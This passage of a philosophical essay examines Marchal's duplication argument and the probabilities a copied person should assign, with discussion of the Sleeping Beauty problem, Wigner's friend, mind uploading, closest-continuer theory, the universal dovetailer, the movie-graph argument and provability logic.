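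None of this directly settles what the traveller should think before the scan. Tegmark gives 50-50 odds both before and after the cloning. Sebens and Carroll think that an observer who knows the quantum state and how it will evolve has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, though they do offer her rules for making decisions. The physicists Caroline Jones and Markus Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, suggest a way to apply the later credence before the scan. If the traveller thinks that she will next experience being one of the copies, and knows that both will give each city one half before opening their eyes, she should give each city one half now. The first condition is the main point in dispute, since Saunders accepts that she should expect to be just one of the copies and Greaves does not.

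### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have a similar dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which no one is copied. Experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she must say how confident she is that the coin landed heads. "Thirders", including Elga, give each of the three possible awakenings equal credence and answer 1/3. "Halfers", including David Lewis, answer 1/2, because she already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up.

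Like the woman behind the closed door, Sleeping Beauty cannot tell which of several identical situations she is in. But she also does not know how the coin landed, which is an ordinary fact. Under Elga's indifference principle, she should treat Monday and Tuesday as equally likely if the coin landed tails. The principle does not apply between heads and tails, since those belong to different possible worlds, so the thirder answer needs a further argument.

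Jones and Müller describe a case in which the number of copies depends on a coin toss. Two people, Freya and Wigner, go to sleep in a laboratory, where someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine turns Freya into, say, nine identical people, but does not copy Wigner. Across many such laboratories, there would be about nine Freyas who see heads for every one who sees tails, and about as many Wigners who see heads as see tails. By indifference, Freya should be 90% confident of heads and Wigner only 50%.

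Jones and Müller apply these numbers to a single laboratory by also assuming that Freya's prediction would not change if she learnt which laboratory she was in before the toss. Freya and Wigner then disagree about one coin, although they know the same facts and reason from the same theory. Their disagreement violates a third assumption, that if you are certain that a colleague with your facts and theory is almost sure of something, you can be almost sure of it too. Jones and Müller prove that the three assumptions cannot all hold. The conflict counts against treating indifference as a rule for every case of copying, but it does not arise for Marchal's traveller, whose machines always build two people.

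### Is there a probability to find?

In *Duplication versus probability*, Stuart Armstrong argues against treating duplication as a kind of chance. Suppose you are carrying an urgent message to your general and fall into a deep hole. A lever at the bottom will create a duplicate of you outside the hole. You could instead break the lever open and climb out on its wiring, with a 50% chance of success. If the message matters most, you should pull the lever, because your duplicate will certainly deliver it. Likewise, if Marchal's traveller carries a letter for Moscow, she can be sure that it will arrive, whatever probability she gives to seeing Moscow herself.

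The example shows that duplication and a coin toss can differ greatly in value, but it does not settle what she should expect to experience. Armstrong accepts that someone with purely selfish goals might treat the two alike. He has a separate argument against assigning probabilities in duplication. Suppose you keep your eyes closed for ten seconds after pulling the lever, and five seconds in, the machine creates a million more duplicates outside the hole. If they remember those five seconds too, indifference requires your credence that you are still at the bottom to fall from one half to less than one in a million, even though you notice nothing. Armstrong thinks that the copies are effectively the same agent until they can tell themselves apart, and that it is meaningless to ask where you will "really" end up. One reader replied that nobody claims duplication is identical to probability,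 only that after many rounds nearly all the duplicates will have seen results that look random.

Jones and Müller are more sympathetic to the traveller's question, but they deny that present physics can provide an answer. They use the name Restriction A for a limit on physical theories. For some experiments, a theory does not supply joint probabilities for what all the agents will observe, even when the experiment is completely described. When a machine copies Freya into a blue room and a green room, classical physics does not supply even the single probability that Freya will see blue. An outside observer, Wigner, cannot find this probability by repeating the experiment, because every run produces one Freya who sees blue and one who sees green. If he went through the machine repeatedly and kept a tally, there would be many Wigners with different tallies. Freya may still assign a probability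 of one half, but she would be adding a rule to physics.

Müller has proposed such a rule, and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen disputes it with him in a joint paper, *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026). They consider someone who learns that a computer will simulate many slightly different copies of her when she next falls asleep. She wants to know whether to expect to wake up in the simulation, and as which copy. From physics she can learn only that there is one of her now and that there will be many later. Müller thinks her question still has an answer. In his theory, Algorithmic Idealism, reality consists fundamentally of first-person states, and a person is more likely to move to a next state that a short computer program could produce from the present one. Two similar successors then each have a probability of about one half. Nine identical Moscows would be nine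 representations of a single state, so their number should make no difference.

McQueen objects that Müller has not said what these probabilities are probabilities of. If they describe a self that jumps from one state to another, after a duplication the self is in only one of the two bodies and nobody is in the other. If selves are bundles of connected states, something has to connect the states, and Müller's states have no place in space or time to connect them. Müller answers that all the copies are equally conscious and that no self jumps. He compares his probabilities to those of quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

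He also considers an agent called Alice whom a machine duplicates repeatedly. Some of her successors will have very untypical records and may reject the theory, but Müller says you are very unlikely to end up as one of them. This argument has the same difficulty as Marchal's ten rounds, because "very unlikely" already depends on the weights Müller is defending. McQueen and Müller agree that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work, and that outside observers cannot in general check them by repeating an experiment.

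## What follows for uploading, and for Marchal's theory of physics?

Marchal does not need an exact probability to go on from step 3. In steps 4 to 6 he changes the conditions of the duplication and argues that the traveller should keep whatever weights she gave to the two cities. In each step, her survival in both cities follows from comp, but keeping the weights also requires his rule that changes she cannot notice do not affect what she should expect.

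### A delay, a surviving original, a simulated city

At step 4, the machine in Washington rebuilds the traveller at once and the machine in Moscow does so a year later. Given comp, she survives in Moscow however long the delay, just as she survived the year's delay at step 2. But comp does not determine how much weight Moscow should have. Someone could propose that a copy loses half its weight for every year the record spends in storage. The two women would write the same diaries either way, so the diaries could not refute the proposal. Marchal's rule excludes it because neither woman can detect the delay.

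At step 5, the machine in Brussels scans the traveller without harming her, and another machine builds a copy in Amsterdam. Marchal treats this as a duplication from Brussels to both Brussels and Amsterdam, with no delay in Brussels. The traveller could not notice if a machine destroyed her and instantly rebuilt her on the spot, so she should expect the same as if it had. If each city had a probability of one half at step 3, staying in Brussels now has a probability of only one half. Marchal admits that this is counterintuitive, since the machine in Brussels only takes a very precise picture of her. If the traveller was certain she would stay in Brussels, the woman in Amsterdam would find that this was wrong, but she could never convince the woman in Brussels.

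The destinations at step 6 are simulations. If a computer can emulate the traveller, it can also emulate enough of Washington or Moscow to fool her for a while, or for longer with a more detailed simulation. Given comp, she survives there too. Marchal again concludes that the weights do not change.

He says this follows directly from comp, but comp is a hypothesis about survival and experience and doesn't include anything about weights. His rule also causes problems if he applies it without limits, as he found when he considered nine identical simulations of Moscow. Steps 4 to 6 need only a weaker version, in which moving a copy to another time, place or kind of hardware doesn't change its weight. A reader can accept step 3 and still reject this weaker version.

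### Uploading a person

In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) asks whether a mind transferred to a computer would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. A laboratory might freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer, and load the result into a simulation. A future scanner might instead record a living brain without damaging it. Someone who accepts comp has already answered yes to both questions, at least for an upload at the right level of detail.

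| Procedure | What follows from comp | What equal weights add |
|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys the brain and the upload starts at once. | She survives as the upload. | Nothing |
| The scan destroys the brain and the upload starts years later. | She survives as the upload and notices no gap. | Nothing |
| The scan leaves the brain intact and the upload starts at once. | She survives as the woman who walks away and as the upload. | One half for each |
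| The scan leaves the brain intact and the upload starts years later. | She survives as the woman who walks away and as the upload. | One half for each, however long the delay |

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to accept a gradual replacement of one's neurons but regard a destructive scan as death, as many people do. They imagine a procedure that replaces every neuron at the same instant. It differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and from scan-and-copy only in where the new brain is, since both of these last two procedures could produce atomically identical brains. Anyone who thinks that gradual replacement preserves the person and scan-and-copy kills her has to explain how a difference in speed or location could matter so much.

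Chalmers is more cautious. He thinks a good enough upload would be conscious, but points out that a perfect twin of his would also be conscious without being him. He describes a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally regards himself as Dave, with a right to Dave's possessions and friends, and DigiDave as a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave, so a destructive upload would not be Dave either. Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive a destructive upload, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo one.

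Marchal would have to reject the starting point, that DigiDave is not Dave. BioDave's confidence is weak evidence for that starting point, because he would feel just as confident if DigiDave were an equally good survivor. But BioDave's claim to the house and the friends does not depend on his confidence, and the law would need some way to choose between him and DigiDave.

### A thousand continuations

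Suppose a clinic scans a woman without harming her, and she walks home. Ten years later, an operator starts 999 copies from the stored scan, each in a different simulated room, so that no two have the same experiences. Before the scan, she has 1,000 continuations. If they all have equal weight, steps 4 to 6 imply that she should give a probability of 1/1,000 to walking home and 999/1,000 to finding herself in a simulated room.

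This seems absurd. As she lies down in the scanner, she should be almost certain that she will not see the street outside, even though everyone at the clinic will see her get up and leave, and she will live for ten years before any of the copies exists. Her expectation should also depend on what the operator decides ten years later. If he starts only one copy, she should have given walking home a probability of one half, and if he deletes the file, she should have been certain of it.

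Marchal accepted this kind of dependence in his January 2000 message, where he wrote that the traveller's survival does not depend on faraway events but her expectations do. This follows because the copies are independent. No event in Moscow can prevent her from surviving in Washington, so a machine in Moscow adds a continuation without removing the one she had. Marchal was writing about distance in space, and step 4 extends the point to time. The operator sends nothing into the past. The woman walks home whatever he does, and he affects only how many other people will remember lying down in the scanner.

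Walking home would not show her that the calculation was wrong, because one of the thousand was bound to walk home. The example does show how much the result depends on equal weights. Someone could keep first-person indeterminacy but give the original a fixed weight of one half, with the copies dividing the rest. But this would give the original body a special status, which Marchal rules out at step 5. On Greaves's view, a person who divides should expect each outcome, so the woman can be certain both that she will walk home and that she will wake in each of the rooms.

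### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) offers a way to avoid the example. On his closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later individual is most closely related to her, if the relation is close enough. The woman who walks home keeps her brain and body, so she is the closest continuer and the copies are other people. If the scan had killed her and the operator had started a single copy, that copy would have been her closest continuer.

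Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something so external. At step 3, the two women are equally close to the traveller. If a tie means she does not survive, she survives in Washington only if the Moscow machine breaks down. Marchal cannot accept this, but he claims only that comp contradicts versions of Nozick's theory that define closeness by physical position in space and time. He hopes to find another definition in logic. Faraway events can determine whether the traveller survives according to Nozick, and they change what she should expect according to Marchal.

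### Types and tokens

The philosopher Mark Walker thinks "the same person" is ambiguous. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, he compares a person to *Hamlet*. Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript and each printed copy are distinct objects, but all are tokens of the same type. Uploading preserves a person's type but loses the token. Walker thinks this can be worth accepting. In one of his examples, aliens predict that you will have a severe stroke within twelve hours and offer to replace you with a perfect replica that has healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies can survive, and he expects many people to choose the replica.

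One reader of the paper replied that someone could accept this offer without believing that the replica would be them, because some things matter more than identity. The reader also found it surprising that a person could be an abstract type. Walker's distinction would leave the woman at the clinic with little to be uncertain about, because it is certain that the token on the table will walk home and that her type will also exist in 999 computers. She can ask Marchal's question only if she means something by "I" other than the token or the type.

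### Copying software

Copying a program is much easier than scanning a brain, so a software agent could be the first to face these cases. Jones and Müller compare such an experiment with proposed quantum experiments that would need to reverse everything an observer had done and seen. Howard Wiseman and colleagues suggested using a human-level AI on a quantum computer as the observer. They estimate that the AI would need around ten billion seconds, or several centuries, to think what a person thinks in one second. Ordinary computers have an advantage of at least a factor of ten million, and Jones and Müller estimate that running about ten copies in parallel would slow the AI by a factor of not much more than a hundred. They assume that emulating a brain does not require quantum processing.

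A computer could also merge the copies again. In the full version of their experiment with the blue and green rooms, the machine erases both Freyas' memories of the rooms and combines them into one person. It is unclear whether the Freya who leaves should say that she was in the blue room, the green room or both.

### Step 7: running every program

At step 7, Marchal replaces the 999 copies with infinitely many, produced by a universal dovetailer that runs every program. The dovetailer has to run a little of each program at a time because some never stop, and no mechanical test can exclude all of those while keeping every program that does stop.

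Marchal proves this by contradiction. Suppose there were a language for writing exactly those functions that give an answer for every whole number. Its programs would form a list, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Now define a new function:

g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1

This function always gives an answer, so some program on the list, say Pₖ, must compute it. But then Pₖ(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. The dovetailer therefore has to include programs that may run forever, and it would get stuck if it ran each one to the end before starting the next. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) describes an order that begins with the first step of program 1, then the first step of program 2, the second step of program 1, the second step of program 2, the first step of program 3, and so on.

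Suppose a dovetailer runs forever somewhere in our universe. Given comp, it will reach the traveller's present state infinitely often and compute every possible continuation from there. Marchal argues that she must count all of these continuations as her own. By step 4, it doesn't matter how late they occur. By step 5, the continuation in her original body has no special status, and by step 6, it doesn't matter that the others occur inside a computer.

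This applies even if she never enters a duplicating machine. If she drops a pen, she can predict that it will fall only if she sees it fall in most of the weighted continuations of her present state. Marchal concludes that the laws of physics must come from the measure on those continuations.

Step 7 can fail even if step 3 is sound. If the original body keeps a fixed share of the weight, or if copies get less weight the longer they are delayed, the dovetailer need not dominate the traveller's expectations. The universe might also be too small to run the dovetailer. Marchal calls a universe that can run it "robust". Standish thinks running all the experiences possible within a human lifetime would be enough, though that would still take an immense universe. If the universe ends before the dovetailer reaches its first conscious program, the dovetailer has no effect on what anyone should expect.

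### Step 8: removing the computer

In step 8, Marchal answers the objection that the universe is too small by arguing that consciousness does not attach to physical activity at all. He published the argument in 1988, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin independently published a similar one in 1989.

In Marchal's version, an artificial brain consists of parts on a glass plate that signal to each other with light. Someone films the plate during a conscious experience, cuts the connections, and projects the film onto the plate. The parts go through the same states as before but no longer respond to each other, so they are not carrying out the computation. If consciousness depended only on physical activity, the experience should still occur. But the plate no longer contributes anything, so the film should be enough without it. Since motion is relative, even a stationary film would then be conscious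 whenever an observer moved past it.

An obvious objection is that the original brain would have reacted differently to a different input, while the film would not. Maudlin's version deals with this by adding spare machines to a simple playback device, each ready to take over if anything departs from the recording. Nothing does, so the spare machines never operate. The device would now respond correctly to any input, yet it differs from the plain playback only in having idle equipment. A materialist who thinks this difference matters has to say that connecting idle equipment can make a device conscious.

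Marchal concludes that an experience belongs to a type of computation rather than to an event at a particular time and place. Given arithmetical realism, the third claim in comp, he thinks arithmetic already contains the dovetailer's entire run, so step 7 needs no physical computer.

There are several ways to resist this. Maudlin saw the same conflict between comp and materialism, but tried to keep materialism by changing comp. Standish reports an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein, who classes Maudlin's playback device as an oracle machine, which is supplied with answers it has not computed. Klein doubts that consciousness could depend on such a machine. Standish adds that the film has to come from an earlier run of the brain. The experience may belong to that run, and replaying the film need not produce it again. A materialist could also insist that idle parts matter. Consciousness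 might depend on unused capacities, just as a bridge's strength depends on how it would behave under loads it never carries.

In Evgenii Rudnyi's discussion thread *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness* (2017), Marchal suggested avoiding step 8 by never assuming a fundamental physical universe. He compared people who insist on one to creationists who accept the evidence for evolution but say God was needed to make it possible. This shortcut relies heavily on his view of arithmetic. Someone can agree that there are timeless truths about every computation and still deny that those truths have experiences. The issue does not arise in step 3, where all the machines are physical.

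### The missing measure

Even if steps 7 and 8 succeed, Marchal still has to find the measure. In his 2000 message, he gives weight to whole computations to avoid predicting that everyone sees white noise. The computations that stop can be listed one by one, but those that never stop are at least as numerous as the real numbers, because the dovetailer also supplies every possible stream of input. Marchal leaves out the ones that stop and infers that we are immortal. But a computation can run forever without continuing to produce a person, and a history that never ends can still turn into nonsense, so he also needs a reason to expect orderly histories.

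Others have proposed explicit weights. Standish groups together programs that perform the same computation for a certain number of steps. The weight of a group α is

μ(α) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)) uₚ(α)

The sum covers every program p, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, so short programs count for much more than long ones. The factor uₚ(α) is 1 if running p eventually runs a member of the group, and 0 otherwise. The weights of all possible moments add up to infinity, but the ratio between the weights of one moment and the next is well defined. Standish does not calculate this ratio for any physical event.

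Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, proves that under his rule, which also favours short programs, people will probably find themselves in what looks like a world with simple laws. This gives him an answer to the white noise. Since the chances depend only on a person's present state, the operator's decision to start one copy or 999 would not change them for the woman at the clinic. McQueen and Müller describe this as putting induction ahead of counting. However, Müller postulates his rule and does not derive it from comp. The rule also gives no exact probability for a single duplication, because that depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

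The number of copies matters in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007). There, the weight of a conscious computation is the largest number of independent ways a system carries it out. On this view, the total weight of conscious computations can change over time.

### What a machine can prove

Marchal himself asked a more limited question about what a person can be certain of. At step 3, the coffee is certain because it holds in every continuation and there is a continuation. Marchal keeps these two conditions but replaces the traveller with an ideal machine that reasons correctly about arithmetic. The first condition becomes "the machine can prove it", and the second becomes "the machine is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a machine cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. It therefore cannot treat "provable" and "provable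 and consistent" as equivalent, even though an outsider who knows that the machine is correct can see that they apply to the same statements.

To bring in the dovetailer, Marchal restricts the basic statements to those that a long enough computation could verify, such as "there is a number with this checkable property". His notion of certainty, □, then obeys the law

p → □◇p

where ◇p means that not-p is not certain. The logician Robert Goldblatt had shown in 1974 that a logic with this law can express a minimal form of quantum logic, which governs yes-or-no questions about quantum systems. Marchal takes the similarity as early support for comp. However, he obtains three such logics from three slightly different definitions, and he says that he does not know whether this is good news.

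The result is far from a derivation of quantum mechanics. It concerns only outcomes with probability one, so it doesn't give the traveller's probability of one half or a reason to think that white noise is rare. In 2004 Marchal left open whether his logics violate Bell's inequality, as quantum mechanics does. He regards such comparisons with physics as tests of comp. But a mismatch would refute comp only if steps 4 to 8 and his translation into logic were all correct, and any of them could be wrong even if step 3 is right.
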